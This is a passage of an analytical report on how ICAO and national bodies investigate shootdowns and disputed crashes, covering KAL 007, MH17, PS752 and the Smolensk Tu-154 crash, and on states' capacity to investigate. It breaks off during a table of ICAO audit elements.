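No article of the Chicago Convention expressly lets ICAO investigate a shootdown, so the Council has relied on two general ones. Article 54(n) requires the Council to consider any matter relating to the Convention that a member state refers to it. Article 55(e) allows it, at a state's request, to investigate any situation that may present "avoidable obstacles to the development of international air navigation".

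Lawyers can object to the use of either Article 54(n) or Article 55(e). Under Article 54(n) the Council considers matters, which need not include sending a team abroad to collect evidence. Article 55(e) does mention investigation, but of obstacles to the development of air navigation, and a government could argue that a single missile attack is not one. The Council has not relied consistently on either article. In December 1992, Japan, South Korea and the United States cited Article 54(n) when they asked the Council to reopen an old case, while Russia made the same request without citing the article, according to the Council minutes. That month ICAO told the International Court of Justice that it had handled an Iranian complaint under the Convention, "in particular Articles 54 and 55". In 2021 it used Article 55(e) for an inquiry into Belarus.

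The choice of article matters less than the fact that neither obliges a state to admit ICAO's team, produce witnesses or hand over recordings. Such an inquiry is also not an Annex 13 investigation, as ICAO's Secretary General reminded the Council in 1992. The team therefore lacks the unrestricted control over wreckage and recorders that the annex gives an investigator-in-charge.

### Korean Air Lines 007: an inquiry without recorders

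On the night of 31 August 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, drifted off course after refuelling in Anchorage. It crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and Sakhalin island, both Soviet territory with important military bases. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Moneron Island, killing everyone on board.

The Soviet government took nearly a week to admit that its fighter had shot down the airliner. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident* (Martynov, 1992), a review of Soviet archives, traces how the official account changed. On 1 September, Soviet diplomats said that an unidentified aircraft had ignored Soviet fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. They mentioned signs of a possible crash near Moneron but not an attack. The next day, the state news agency added that a fighter had fired warning shots. On 6 September, the government said that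 the pilot had carried out an order to "halt the flight". It also accused the United States of using the airliner to spy.

The ICAO Council ordered an inquiry in mid-September. The Soviet Union refused to let the team visit, so the investigators worked from radio calls, foreign radar data and simulator tests. In their December 1983 report, they found no evidence that the crew knew they were off course. Their two main possible explanations were that the pilots had left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading or had entered the wrong starting position into the navigation system. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a panel of technical experts, could not confirm either. In March 1984 the Council condemned the attack and criticised the Soviet Union for not cooperating. Two months later, ICAO's members adopted Article 3 bis of the Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons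 against civil aircraft in flight.

Soviet divers had raised both flight recorders from the seabed in autumn 1983. Secret memos show that the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised against admitting it, partly because the West could use the recordings to support its account. Soviet ships kept pretending to search in order to mislead the Americans and Japanese. The Soviet Union therefore held the tape that could have decided between the two theories about the autopilot that ICAO's team was weighing.

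### How ICAO got the tapes and read them

Russian President Boris Yeltsin published the memos in October 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In November he gave South Korea the recorders' containers, but not the original tapes. In December, the four governments most involved, including Russia, jointly asked ICAO to finish the inquiry. The Council agreed on 18 December, with relatives of three Canadian victims present.

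The secretariat assigned six people, two of them part-time. It also had to work out how to pay for the inquiry, since ICAO had no money set aside. Its first problem was to get the tapes from Russia to a laboratory in a way that the other governments would trust. The interim report by ICAO (1993) describes how it did so:

- On 22 December, the Secretary General wrote to the four governments, which had the status of observers, with the dates and procedures for the read-out.
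- On 7 January 1993, ICAO signed an agreement with France to use the BEA's laboratory. France had been the agreed place for a read-out since 1983. The French experts would work "under the aegis of ICAO", and the agreement covered confidentiality, transport and safekeeping.
- On 8 January, Russia undertook in writing to give ICAO the "original and unaltered" tapes. It handed them over in Paris in front of the other three governments and the press.

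This kept the evidence out of both American and Russian laboratories, and no government had to rely on another's account of the handover. It could not show what had happened to the tapes during more than nine years in Soviet and Russian hands, but investigators could at least compare the cockpit recording with radio calls that ground stations had recorded in 1983.

The team then visited all four countries between 28 January and 13 February. In Russia it met defence officials and three of the divers who had retrieved the recorders, according to ICAO's final paper (1993). The Soviet Union had refused such a visit ten years earlier.

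The Secretary General presented the *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) on 28 May, just over five months after the Council's decision. The data tape showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after leaving Anchorage, which ruled out the theory that the crew had entered a wrong position. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or engaged the navigation system too far from the planned route for it to take over. Investigators also concluded that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane and had not tried every available means of identifying it.

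The Council released the report on 14 June without endorsing it. UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), a telegram from Britain's delegation, explains why. All four governments would accept the sections on facts and analysis, but Russia and South Korea objected, for different reasons, to parts of the conclusions. That morning Britain had convened an informal meeting of South Korea and the "Friendly Twelve", a group of like-minded Council members, to look for a way around the objections. Britain then proposed that the Council treat the conclusions as the investigation team's own opinion, on the grounds that they went beyond the team's instructions to establish the facts. This let the Council avoid settling the objections, and in its resolution it said only that it had "considered" the report.

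This evasion was useful because the public got the full report, and governments that had spent a decade accusing one another accepted the same account of the flight. But the recommendations lacked the Council's authority. ICAO had the same legal powers in 1993 as in 1983. The second inquiry succeeded because Russia's new government was willing to expose what the Soviet government had hidden.

### Three other inquiries

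In a 1998 law thesis, *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders*, Augustin counted four ICAO fact-finding investigations of shootdowns, including those of KAL 007, Iran Air Flight 655 and two light aircraft that Cuba shot down in 1996. In 2021 the Council ordered another inquiry after Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight, although nobody had fired at it.

| | Iran Air 655 (1988) | Two light aircraft off Cuba (1996) | Ryanair 4978 (2021–2022) |
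|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A US warship shot down an Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people | A Cuban fighter shot down two planes flown by an exile group, Brothers to the Rescue, killing four people | Belarus diverted a flight from Athens to Vilnius to Minsk over a bomb threat, then arrested a dissident journalist and his companion |
| Who asked | Iran | The UN Security Council, after a US complaint | Several governments |
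| Who cooperated | All the states concerned | Cuba and the United States both supplied evidence, but their radar tracks conflicted | Belarus only in part |
| Finding | The ship's crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and sent most warnings on a military frequency it could not receive | Both planes were outside Cuban airspace, and Cuba had not tried other means, such as radio contact | The threat was deliberately false, and senior Belarusian officials were behind the diversion |
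| Result | The Council deplored the "accidental destruction" of the airliner; in 1996 the United States agreed to compensate families | The Security Council condemned the use of weapons against civil aircraft | The Council condemned Belarus in July 2022 |

Iran received much less from the Council than it wanted. According to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), Iran wanted the Council to condemn the attack, recognise an international crime, hold the United States responsible, call for compensation and appeal for all foreign forces to leave the Gulf. The resolution of March 1989 did none of this. It named an American warship but attributed the loss to "events and errors in identification". The Council did have the Air Navigation Commission study the team's safety recommendations, and it urged states to coordinate civil and military flights better.

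The Council had been much harsher towards the Soviet Union in 1984, although the Soviet forces had also misidentified an airliner. Cooperation explains part of the difference, since the United States admitted the shootdown on the day it happened and helped ICAO's team, while the Soviet Union refused to let the team visit. But it doesn't fully explain why the Council condemned the Soviet attack and only deplored the American one. The comparison supports Augustin's conclusion that political factors had "clearly" influenced the Council's decisions in these cases.

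The technical teams were more consistent. In the Cuban case, investigators could not reconcile the two governments' radar tracks, so they used evidence that neither government controlled, the recorded position of a cruise ship whose passengers and crew had seen one of the attacks.

In the Ryanair case, ICAO's investigators concluded in their first report, in January 2022, that the bomb threat was false, but they could not determine who was responsible. Belarus had not supplied some important recordings or made the air traffic controller available. The controller later left the country and spoke to investigators, and the updated report in July identified the role of senior officials. As with KAL 007, investigators got the answer after the suspect government lost control of the evidence.

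### How Article 84 works

Fact-finding can establish how an attack happened, but not whether a state broke the law. For a decision on that, a state can apply to the Council under Article 84, which covers disagreements over the Convention and its annexes that negotiation cannot settle. The accused state can first object that the Council lacks jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the case. If the objection fails, the Council considers the merits and holds a vote in which the parties' allies can take part, although the parties themselves cannot.

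The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, or to a tribunal that both sides accept. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends most Council rulings until the court decides. Article 88 requires ICAO's Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a state that does not comply with a final ruling.

States rarely use the Article 84 procedure. ICAO counted three cases up to 1992: two between India and Pakistan, in 1952 and 1971, and one between Britain and Spain, in 1969. Iran did not invoke Article 84 over Flight 655, so the Council never had to decide whether the United States had broken the Convention.

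### The MH17 ruling and Russia's appeal

Australia and the Netherlands brought the MH17 case to the ICAO Council in March 2022, more than seven years after the crash. The Council rejected Russia's objection to its jurisdiction, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia walked out of the proceedings in June 2024. Its foreign ministry said that Russia had been given no chance to take part in the investigation and that the Council was not a suitable place for seeking the truth, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024). Russia did have no chance to take part in the criminal inquiry, but it had an accredited representative in the Dutch safety investigation.

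On 12 May 2025, the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law" and that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations. ICAO said the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The Council issued its reasons on 30 June. It also ordered the three governments to negotiate in good faith over full reparations, according to the European Union's *Ukraine* (2026), a statement for the twelfth anniversary of the crash. Australia and the Netherlands asked for talks twice in August. Russia did not reply, and on 18 September it appealed to the ICJ.

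Russia's main argument rests on Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia argues that the Convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no power to hear the case. The Council had read the article more narrowly. In its view, a state does not violate Article 3 bis if its use of force complies with the UN Charter or its wartime operations comply with the laws of war, which implies that unlawful attacks are still covered.

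Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further and argues that a state that starts a war illegally cannot use that war to escape its treaty duties. Pezzano concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Council's reading is more practical because judges could apply it without deciding who started the war. If the ICJ accepts Russia's argument instead, the Council will not be able to rule on shootdowns in war zones, where airliners most need protection.

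Russia also attacks the evidence. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, notes that the Council relied on the Dutch Safety Board's report and the work of the criminal investigators. The Netherlands, a party to the case, took part in both inquiries and so helped produce the evidence against Russia. The objection is reasonable, but Russia weakened it by leaving before the final phase, when it could have challenged the evidence. Foysal expects the ICJ to re-examine the law and the facts, while giving some weight to the Council's judgement that the reports were reliable.

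The Council never ordered its own fact-finding in this case. Russia says it proposed a full international investigation and that the Council refused for political reasons. A secretariat team would still have needed Russia to produce its missile crew. But the team could have reviewed the Dutch evidence independently, which would have made the ruling harder to dismiss.

The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. A month earlier, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had said that it rested on nine grounds, that the case had moved on to the merits, and that the Council's ruling was suspended in the meantime, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), five governments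 called in September for full cooperation, but for now nothing obliges Russia to negotiate.

### The PS752 case and Iran's appeal

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a similar case against Iran on 8 January 2024, four years after Iranian forces shot down Flight PS752. The case has not reached the merits. Iran objected that the four states had never negotiated properly because they insisted that Iran first admit breaking the law. It also argued that Britain had no right to bring a claim without proving that British citizens were on board.

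The Council rejected both objections on 17 March 2025, by 21 votes to 4 with 8 abstentions. According to Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), each side had 30 minutes to speak and five to reply, and Council members then voted by secret ballot on both objections at once, without questions or discussion.

The reasons for the decision also changed after the vote. The text members had when they voted said that Britain could sue because it was a state "concerned in a disagreement", and deferred the question of its rights. The version Iran received in April said that Britain was "specially affected". Brazil dissented, arguing that negotiations are not genuine if one side must admit responsibility before they begin.

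Iran is not a neutral source, but it quotes both versions of the decision, which differ in an important way. A court that rewrote its reasons after the judges had voted would face serious criticism. The flaw may not win Iran the appeal, because in a 2020 case between Qatar and its neighbours, the ICJ declined to consider whether procedural faults could overturn a Council decision that was legally correct.

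Iran appealed on 17 April 2025, and ICAO's proceedings have been on hold since, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, from a website devoted to the victims' case. The four states filed their written reply on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). The ICJ appears not to have ruled by early December.

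The same four states are also suing Iran directly at the ICJ under the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on sabotage and other attacks against civil aviation. Iran has challenged the court's jurisdiction in this case too (ICJ, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020*, 2025). Nearly seven years after the crash, no international court or council has decided whether Iran broke the law.

### Governments as judges

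Council members represent governments and take instructions from them, so they cannot be neutral in the way judges should be. Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the Council politically biased and controlled by the West. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but members would still answer to their governments whichever bloc had the most votes. A representative can vote even if their government sells weapons to one side or lost citizens in the crash, as long as that government is not a party to the case.

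The right of appeal to the ICJ is a partial remedy, because ICJ judges sit as individuals and must explain their decisions. For many years the Council gave the court little to review. Foysal points out that it issued decisions on jurisdiction without stating its reasons, although its rules required them. The MH17 decision did include reasons of fact and law, so the court can now review the Council's work properly. However, a state that wants to avoid paying reparations can delay them for several years by appealing.

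The secretariat's teams have a better record. Their findings on KAL 007 were acceptable to all four governments, and in the Cuban and Ryanair cases they reached conclusions that embarrassed the state responsible. But they are not fully independent of the Council, which decides whether to open an inquiry and can decline to endorse the result. They also cannot establish what happened if the suspected state hides its evidence, as the Soviet Union did in 1983.

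ICAO is therefore more convincing as an investigator than as a judge, and it would be more convincing still if its technical staff could publish findings without waiting for governments to vote. States that set up an international body for AI incidents could give its investigators that right from the start. They would also need to give the investigators a right to the evidence, which ICAO's teams have never had.

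## Why did the Polish and Russian investigation of the Smolensk crash break down?

On 10 April 2010 a Polish Air Force Tupolev Tu-154M tried to land in fog at Smolensk Severny, a Russian military airfield, and crashed short of the runway. All 96 people on board died, including President Lech Kaczyński, his wife, the chiefs of the army, air force and navy, and the head of the central bank. They were travelling to a ceremony at Katyn, where Stalin's secret police had massacred thousands of Poles in 1940. The Soviet Union denied responsibility for the massacre until 1990.

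Nobody had fired at the aircraft, and Poland and Russia began by working together on the investigation. Nine months later they were openly disputing its findings, and Russia still has the wreckage.

### The choice of Annex 13

The Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft, so neither government had to follow Annex 13. They could instead have used a 1993 agreement between their defence ministries on military flights in each other's airspace. In *The crash of Polish Air Force Tu-154 transporting the Polish Delegation*, Omtzigt (2018) explained to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, that the agreement allowed for joint investigations but did not set out in detail how to run one. After a few days at the site, Russia proposed using Annex 13, and the Polish government under Donald Tusk accepted.

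Annex 13 gave Poland the predefined rights of a State of Registry, including the right to comment on the draft report and to get the aircraft back afterwards, but Russia led the inquiry and wrote the report. Under the 1993 agreement, Poland could have claimed an equal say, but it would have had to negotiate each step with a government that already held the site and the evidence. Omtzigt argues that Poland could have insisted on leading. That seems optimistic, since Polish investigators would still have needed Russia's permission to enter a military airfield and question its controllers.

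The choice also affected who looked responsible. A source close to the investigation told The Moscow Times (2010) that on an international civil flight, the crew or possibly someone else on board would bear final responsibility for landing. If the flight was military, as Poland insisted, the airport's ground staff would bear more of it. Poland had accepted civil rules for the investigation without accepting that the flight was civil, so the two countries could still dispute what the controllers should have done.

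### From shared work to a disputed report

On the day of the crash, Russia's president set up a state commission headed by the prime minister, Vladimir Putin. The armed forces' flight safety agency supervised the site for three days. The commission then put the technical investigation under the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates crashes in several former Soviet states.

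Cooperation went well at first. FlightGlobal reported that the committee issued frequent updates to dispel doubts about its openness. Polish experts identified the voices on the cockpit recording. The American manufacturer of the terrain warning system examined it in Redmond while the committee and Poland supervised, and the NTSB took part. Poland's prosecutor general later told the Council of Europe that Polish prosecutors and experts had had "unlimited access" to the remains of the fuselage.

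Other evidence was harder to get. Poland's comments on the draft report included more than 20 pages listing material it had requested from the committee and not received. Its accredited representative, Edmund Klich, warned that Poland would write its own report if the final text did not properly consider its position, according to Avionews' *Smolensk accident*. In December 2010 Tusk called the draft "without question unacceptable". The Moscow Times reported that Russian officials were keen to mend relations with Poland at the time, so hostility between the governments does not explain the quarrel.

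The committee presented its final report in Moscow on 12 January 2011. It also released a video reconstruction with recordings of the pilots' conversations, according to The Moscow Times (2011), although Annex 13 is meant to protect such recordings. The report noted alcohol in the blood of Poland's air force commander, who was in the cockpit but not flying the aircraft. Releasing the recordings and mentioning the alcohol made the report feel like an accusation in Poland.

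The published report also left out 148 pages of Polish comments, HuffPost reported, although Annex 13 required the Interstate Aviation Committee to include or attach them. Russia's Investigative Committee, which runs the criminal case, says its copy came with the comments enclosed. If so, the Interstate Aviation Committee could easily have attached them to the public version too.

Poland published its own report on 29 July 2011. Annex 13 neither provides for nor forbids a second report of this kind. The Polish committee was not independent of government either, since the defence ministry had set it up and the interior minister, Jerzy Miller, chaired it. A senior Russian member of parliament, Andrei Klimov, called the report "not a technical but a political one", according to The Moscow Times (2011).

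### Where the two reports agree and differ

The Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report* and the Polish Committee for Investigation of National Aviation Accidents' *Final Report from the examination of the aviation accident no 192/2010/11* describe largely the same accident. Controllers warned the pilots about the fog, as did the crew of a Polish aircraft that had landed earlier. The captain asked to try an approach, and a controller told him to be ready to climb away at 100 metres.

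The aircraft then descended about twice as fast as it should have. The navigator read out heights from the radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below. The ground before the runway dips by as much as 60 metres, so the crew heard a height of 100 metres three times in eight seconds while the aircraft kept descending. The captain's main altimeter was set to the wrong pressure and read about 165 metres too high, which silenced the terrain warning for a time. The left wing hit a birch tree and lost its outer section, and the aircraft rolled over and hit the ground. Neither committee found that a technical fault had contributed.

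The table shows where the two committees disagreed or placed the emphasis differently.

| | Interstate Aviation Committee, January 2011 | Committee for Investigation of National Aviation Accidents, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's decision | Never decided to abandon the landing, and probably went on descending to look for the ground | Ordered a go-around at about 91 metres above the ground, but the crew carried it out late and tried to use the autopilot |
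| Air force commander in the cockpit | Put psychological pressure on the captain to land | Not among the listed causes or contributing factors |
| Crew training | Captain had recorded only six approaches of this type in command of a Tu-154M, all in good weather | The air force had trained the captain, co-pilot and navigator hastily and against its own regulations |
| Controllers' experience | Qualified under Russian military rules | Landing controller had worked nine shifts in that role in a year and had not passed a practical exam at Smolensk |
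| Controller's position calls | Within the tolerance shown on the radar screen, and not a cause | Wrong, and may have reassured the crew |
| Order to level out | The crew did not act on it | The controller gave it too late |
| Airfield | Equipment worked and did not affect the accident | Lighting was below standard, and overgrown trees hid some lights and may have impaired the radar |
| Weather observations | Good enough to warn the crew in time | Below basic international requirements |

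The most important disagreement was over the landing controller's position calls. The controller told the crew five times that they were on the correct path. The Polish committee calculated that the plane was 130 metres too high at the first call and 20 metres too low at the last. The Interstate Aviation Committee acknowledged that the controller's screen showed too steep a path. It argued that a pilot who followed a steeper path would be too high rather than too low, so the error could not have caused an early descent.

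The geometry is correct, but it does not answer the Polish objection. The Polish account is more convincing here because a crew that keeps hearing that its position is correct has less reason to check its height, whichever way the screen is wrong.

Even so, the Polish committee's report "primarily faults the flight crew", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Another Look at Smolensk*. The report also strongly criticised the Polish air force, and its formal list of causes and contributing factors includes neither the lights nor the trees. The two committees could probably have published one report with a Polish dissent on the controllers.

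### The explosion theory and its reversal

Law and Justice (PiS), the party led by the dead president's twin brother, Jarosław Kaczyński, accepted neither report. After it won power in 2015, the defence ministry set up a subcommittee to reinvestigate the crash. In April 2018 the subcommittee concluded that several explosions had destroyed the aircraft in the air. Prosecutors separately examined whether Polish officials had committed "diplomatic treason" by cooperating with Russia in 2010.

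Tusk became prime minister again in December 2023. His defence minister dissolved the subcommittee within days, and the government returned to the 2011 report as its official account. Prosecutors closed the treason case in August 2026, after ten years and almost 500 witnesses, according to WP Wiadomości's *Umorzenie śledztwa ws. "zdrady dyplomatycznej". Prokuratura o powodach* (2026). Their spokesman, Przemysław Nowak, said the authorities had not acted against Poland's interests or intended to (Gazeta.pl's *Katastrofa smoleńska. Prokuratura*).

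On 27 November 2026 prosecutors published the findings of 22 experts from Poland, the United States, Britain, Hungary, Denmark and Ireland. The experts blamed an unstable approach, a misjudged height and a late decision to abandon the landing, and they ruled out a technical failure or an explosion (Prokuratura Krajowa's *Opinia biegłych o przyczynach katastrofy smoleńskiej*). Some samples contained very small traces of substances that can occur in explosives. The prosecutors said these traces did not in themselves point to an explosion (Niezalezna.pl's *Prokuratura* (2026)).

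The new findings are closer to the 2011 Polish report than to the Russian one on two points. The experts found errors by the controllers as well as the crew, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Crew and controller errors, not an explosion* (2026). They also found that the captain had decided to abort the landing about 15 seconds before the crash, which matches when the Polish committee said the order was given.

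Prosecutors first appointed the team of experts in 2019, when PiS was in government, but PiS politicians still called the announcement of its findings a "manipulation" (Tilles, *Poland releases international expert findings that Smolensk air disaster was an accident*, 2026). Antoni Macierewicz, a former PiS defence minister who had led the subcommittee, also rejected the conclusions (Euronews, *Smolensk crash*, 2026). By then the criminal investigation had lasted 16 years and cost about 80 million złoty (OKO.press, *Prokuratura obala kłamstwo smoleńskie Macierewicza. Biegli*, 2026). Prosecutors have indicated that a final decision may come soon, Lenta.ru reported.

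The experts had no access to the wreckage or the crash site, and worked from photographs, recordings, laboratory results and documents. People who doubt the findings can always say that the experts never saw the aircraft, although this does not make an explosion more likely.

### The wreckage and the original recorders

When the Interstate Aviation Committee finished its work, it passed the flight recorders and aircraft fragments to Russia's criminal investigators. Poland has copies of the recordings. According to *Польша прекратила дело о "дипломатической измене", связанное с крушением Ту-154* (Ананьева, 2026), Miller signed a memorandum in 2010 under which Russia would supply copies and hand over the originals once its own investigation ended. Russia's criminal case was apparently still open in 2018, so Russia had a reason to keep the originals long after the safety investigation ended.

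Omtzigt argued that Russia had to return everything. Annex 13 requires the State of Occurrence to release an aircraft once the investigation no longer needs it. "Investigation" here means the safety investigation, which ended in January 2011. Russia could have replied that Article 26 of the Convention puts national law ahead of ICAO's procedure, and that Russian criminal law lets it hold evidence. But the two governments had agreed to apply the annex, not the Convention, so Omtzigt thought Russia could not use an exception found only in the Convention.

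Omtzigt also argued more simply that Russia abused its rights by keeping the wreckage for more than seven years, because its investigators had full access throughout and could preserve the evidence in other ways. This argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on separating the annex from its treaty. Russia refused to answer questions or arrange a visit, so it never gave its side.

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, adopted this position in October 2018 and called on Russia to return the wreckage without further delay, but its resolutions do not bind governments. Poland would also have struggled to bring the case to the ICAO Council, because Russia could argue that the Convention's dispute procedure does not cover a military aircraft. In November 2026 Russia was still refusing to hand over the wreckage.

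### Law, the investigators or politics?

The choice of Annex 13 put Russia in charge of judging its own airfield and controllers, and PiS has blamed it for giving Russia control. But Russia would have held the evidence under the 1993 agreement too. The committee also broke the rule on comments, the one that would have helped Poland most in January 2011. A different legal basis would have helped only if Russia had followed it more faithfully than it followed Annex 13. The main legal weakness was that Poland had no practical way to enforce Annex 13, which applied only by agreement.

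The investigating body's conduct explains the original breakdown better. The Interstate Aviation Committee is formally a regional organisation, but a presidential decree gives it legal status as an organ of Russia, according to PACE (2016). It also acts for Russia on airworthiness and airfields, so it had a regulator's interests as well as an investigator's. One of the investigation's two deputy heads came from the Russian armed forces, which ran the airfield and employed the controllers. Given who was on the team, the committee needed to be especially open about Polish objections, but it left them out.

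Politics helps explain why the dispute lasted, but Polish politics cannot explain the failure in 2010. The government that rejected the draft had chosen to cooperate and had every reason to want cooperation to succeed. Later, PiS had reason to keep the case open because it could accuse its main rival of a cover-up. By keeping the wreckage, Russia helped sustain the suspicion that it had something to hide. Returning the wreckage in 2011 would not have convinced everyone in Poland, given how PiS received the work of experts appointed while it was in power, but it would have let Polish investigators test the explosion theory on the aircraft itself.

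## What if a state cannot investigate, and who checks that it does?

Poland and Russia quarrelled over the Smolensk crash, but both had trained investigators and laboratories. Many governments have neither, yet Annex 13 gives a country with one airport the same duties after a crash as it gives the United States.

ICAO audits its member states, and by the end of 2024 only 44% of them had an independent investigation authority, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Only 38% had a working procedure for investigating serious incidents, and fewer than a quarter had a complete training programme for investigators. More than half did not supply all the protective gear, communications and transport that investigators need.

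A small country may go for years without a major crash, so its government has little reason to keep investigators on staff. In 2025 ICAO counted 85 accidents worldwide, four of them fatal, on scheduled flights by aeroplanes of more than 5,700 kg, so more than 100 of its 193 member states had none. Investigators without cases get little practice, and the good ones can often earn more in the industry. About 45% of states could not reliably recruit and keep enough qualified people in their aviation or investigation authorities. A laboratory for damaged flight recorders is even harder to justify if a country might use it once in a decade.

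### Delegation and borrowed investigators

A state that lacks investigators can delegate all or part of an investigation. For example, it could keep the lead but ask France to read the recorders. It can also borrow people from other states. Nigeria's investigation bureau has supported Liberia and Ghana, its director general told a regional meeting (Ghana News Agency, *Aviation Safety*, 2025). The United Arab Emirates sponsors ICAO workshops on delegation (Uniting Aviation, *We are building stronger aviation safety and accident investigation through regional cooperation*).

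Annex 13 requires a state to have its own investigation authority even if it delegates every investigation, though ICAO suggests that one to three people could be enough. They would formally open each investigation and then deal with whoever was running it. The state also keeps the ultimate responsibility.

Governments would do best to agree on these arrangements before a crash. Otherwise, officials who have never handled a crash must negotiate over costs and custody of the wreckage in the first days after it.

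Borrowing expertise from another country can also create a conflict of interest, as in the EgyptAir case, because several of the countries with the strongest investigation authorities also build aircraft.

### Two regional bodies

Neighbouring countries can instead share a team. According to a presentation by Ferrante for Europe's network of investigation authorities, a regional organisation spreads costs and experience but may coordinate less smoothly with local authorities just after an accident. Investigators from another country may not know, for instance, which police commander controls the site.

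Former Soviet republics created the Interstate Aviation Committee in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. It gave them a shared pool of specialists, so each did not have to build its own. The committee investigates airline crashes in Russia and can do so for its other members. But it is a poor choice when Russia is a suspect. After the Azerbaijan Airlines crash in 2024, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said his government had refused to let the committee investigate because Russian officials dominated it.

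The Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency (BAGAIA) serves seven West African states: Cabo Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. When Charles Erhueh became its commissioner in October 2019, only Nigeria and Cabo Verde had working investigation authorities. When he left six years later, five of the seven states had independent ones, according to Omoh's *Accident Investigation, regional aviation safety cooperation*. In that time, BAGAIA trained more than 450 investigators, and its members completed over 160 investigations and issued over 340 safety recommendations.

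These figures come from Erhueh's own account of his tenure, and they don't show how many investigations BAGAIA ran itself. BAGAIA seems to have worked mainly as a trainer and adviser, helping members build their own authorities. In 2023, for example, it organised a review of Nigeria's bureau by experts from other member states before an ICAO audit. Nigeria's audit score for accident investigation then rose from 84% to 89%.

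BAGAIA does not charge for investigating an accident, according to BusinessDay, and depends on annual subscriptions that members often fail to pay. Unpaid subscriptions have held back training, equipment purchases and help for states that want their own investigators, according to Business & Financial Times' *Fulfil financial obligations to ensure safe airspace*. A government can easily put off paying in a year without a crash, but the agency still has to pay its staff.

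States that delegate to a regional investigator have little independent evidence of its quality. ICAO assesses regional organisations only if they volunteer and cover the cost. The newsletter *USOAP Insight* (2026) names four that ICAO has assessed, in Central America, West Africa, the Pacific and East Africa. All four help states supervise aviation, and none is an accident investigation agency.

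### Proposals for regional or global bureaus

Some critics want permanent international bodies to take over major investigations. The day after a missile hit MH17, Diehl (2014), a former NTSB investigator, called for a "United Nations Transportation Safety Board" in *Malaysia Airlines tragedy proves we need international investigative body*. He considered some national authorities "totally inadequate" for major investigations. He also objected to Malaysia's leading role in the search for answers about Flight MH370, which had disappeared four months earlier, because its government was a major shareholder in the airline. His board would have drawn on existing bodies such as the NTSB, the UK AAIB and France's BEA, because he did not want a large new bureaucracy.

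After Iran shot down PS752, the Flight Safety Foundation considered calling for regional accident investigation bureaus, according to FlightGlobal's *Flight Safety Foundation considers calling for regional accident investigation bureaus*. It thought they could bring impartiality and expertise to investigations that politics, bias or inexperience might otherwise hamper. In October 2025 the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a separate group that later complained about India's handling of the Air India case, called for reform of the whole Annex 13 system. It argued that the governments and manufacturers that control the flow of information are the ones with the most to lose, but it did not propose a specific body to replace them.

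Sovereignty is the main obstacle to all these plans. Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, an international bureau would need either a change to the treaty or the consent of the state where the aircraft crashed. A government willing to admit the bureau's investigators can already delegate the investigation under Annex 13, and one with something to hide would probably refuse to do either.

A permanent bureau would therefore help most where a government wants a credible investigation but cannot provide one. The government would not have to pick a foreign country to trust, and the bureau would have staff and procedures ready. It would help much less where the government is hostile.

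States would also argue over the choice of staff. The three national authorities that Diehl named are all Western, and Russia, which rejected the Dutch findings on MH17, would hardly have trusted them more than the Dutch. A regional bureau could be worse, because the region may include the suspected state. If a rule had sent every crash in the former Soviet Union to the existing regional body, the Interstate Aviation Committee in Moscow would have investigated MH17.

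When the EU proposed a network of national authorities, Flight International argued that a dispersed committee would produce "squabbling and compromise". It called for a single European agency that other regions could copy, with full powers and no national quotas or rotating chairs. This is a good argument against letting a committee run an investigation, since somebody has to decide which parts to test and what to publish. It applies less to the network the EU created, because one national authority still leads each investigation.

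### How ICAO audits its members

ICAO cannot make a government hire investigators, but it can examine the government's system and publish a score. It launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in 1999, after a rise in accidents, and added accident investigation to the audits in 2005. Since 2013 it has monitored states continuously and chosen which ones to visit partly based on risk. A full audit usually takes about two weeks on site.

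Auditors look for eight *critical elements*, which ICAO regards as the building blocks of a state's safety system. The table shows the average result for each at the end of 2024, across the 159 states that had taken part since the programme changed.

| Critical element | What the state needs | World average |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law suited to its traffic, which gives officials access to aircraft, sites and records | 78.3% |
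| 2. Specific regulations | Detailed national rules that put ICAO's annexes into effect | 74.9% |
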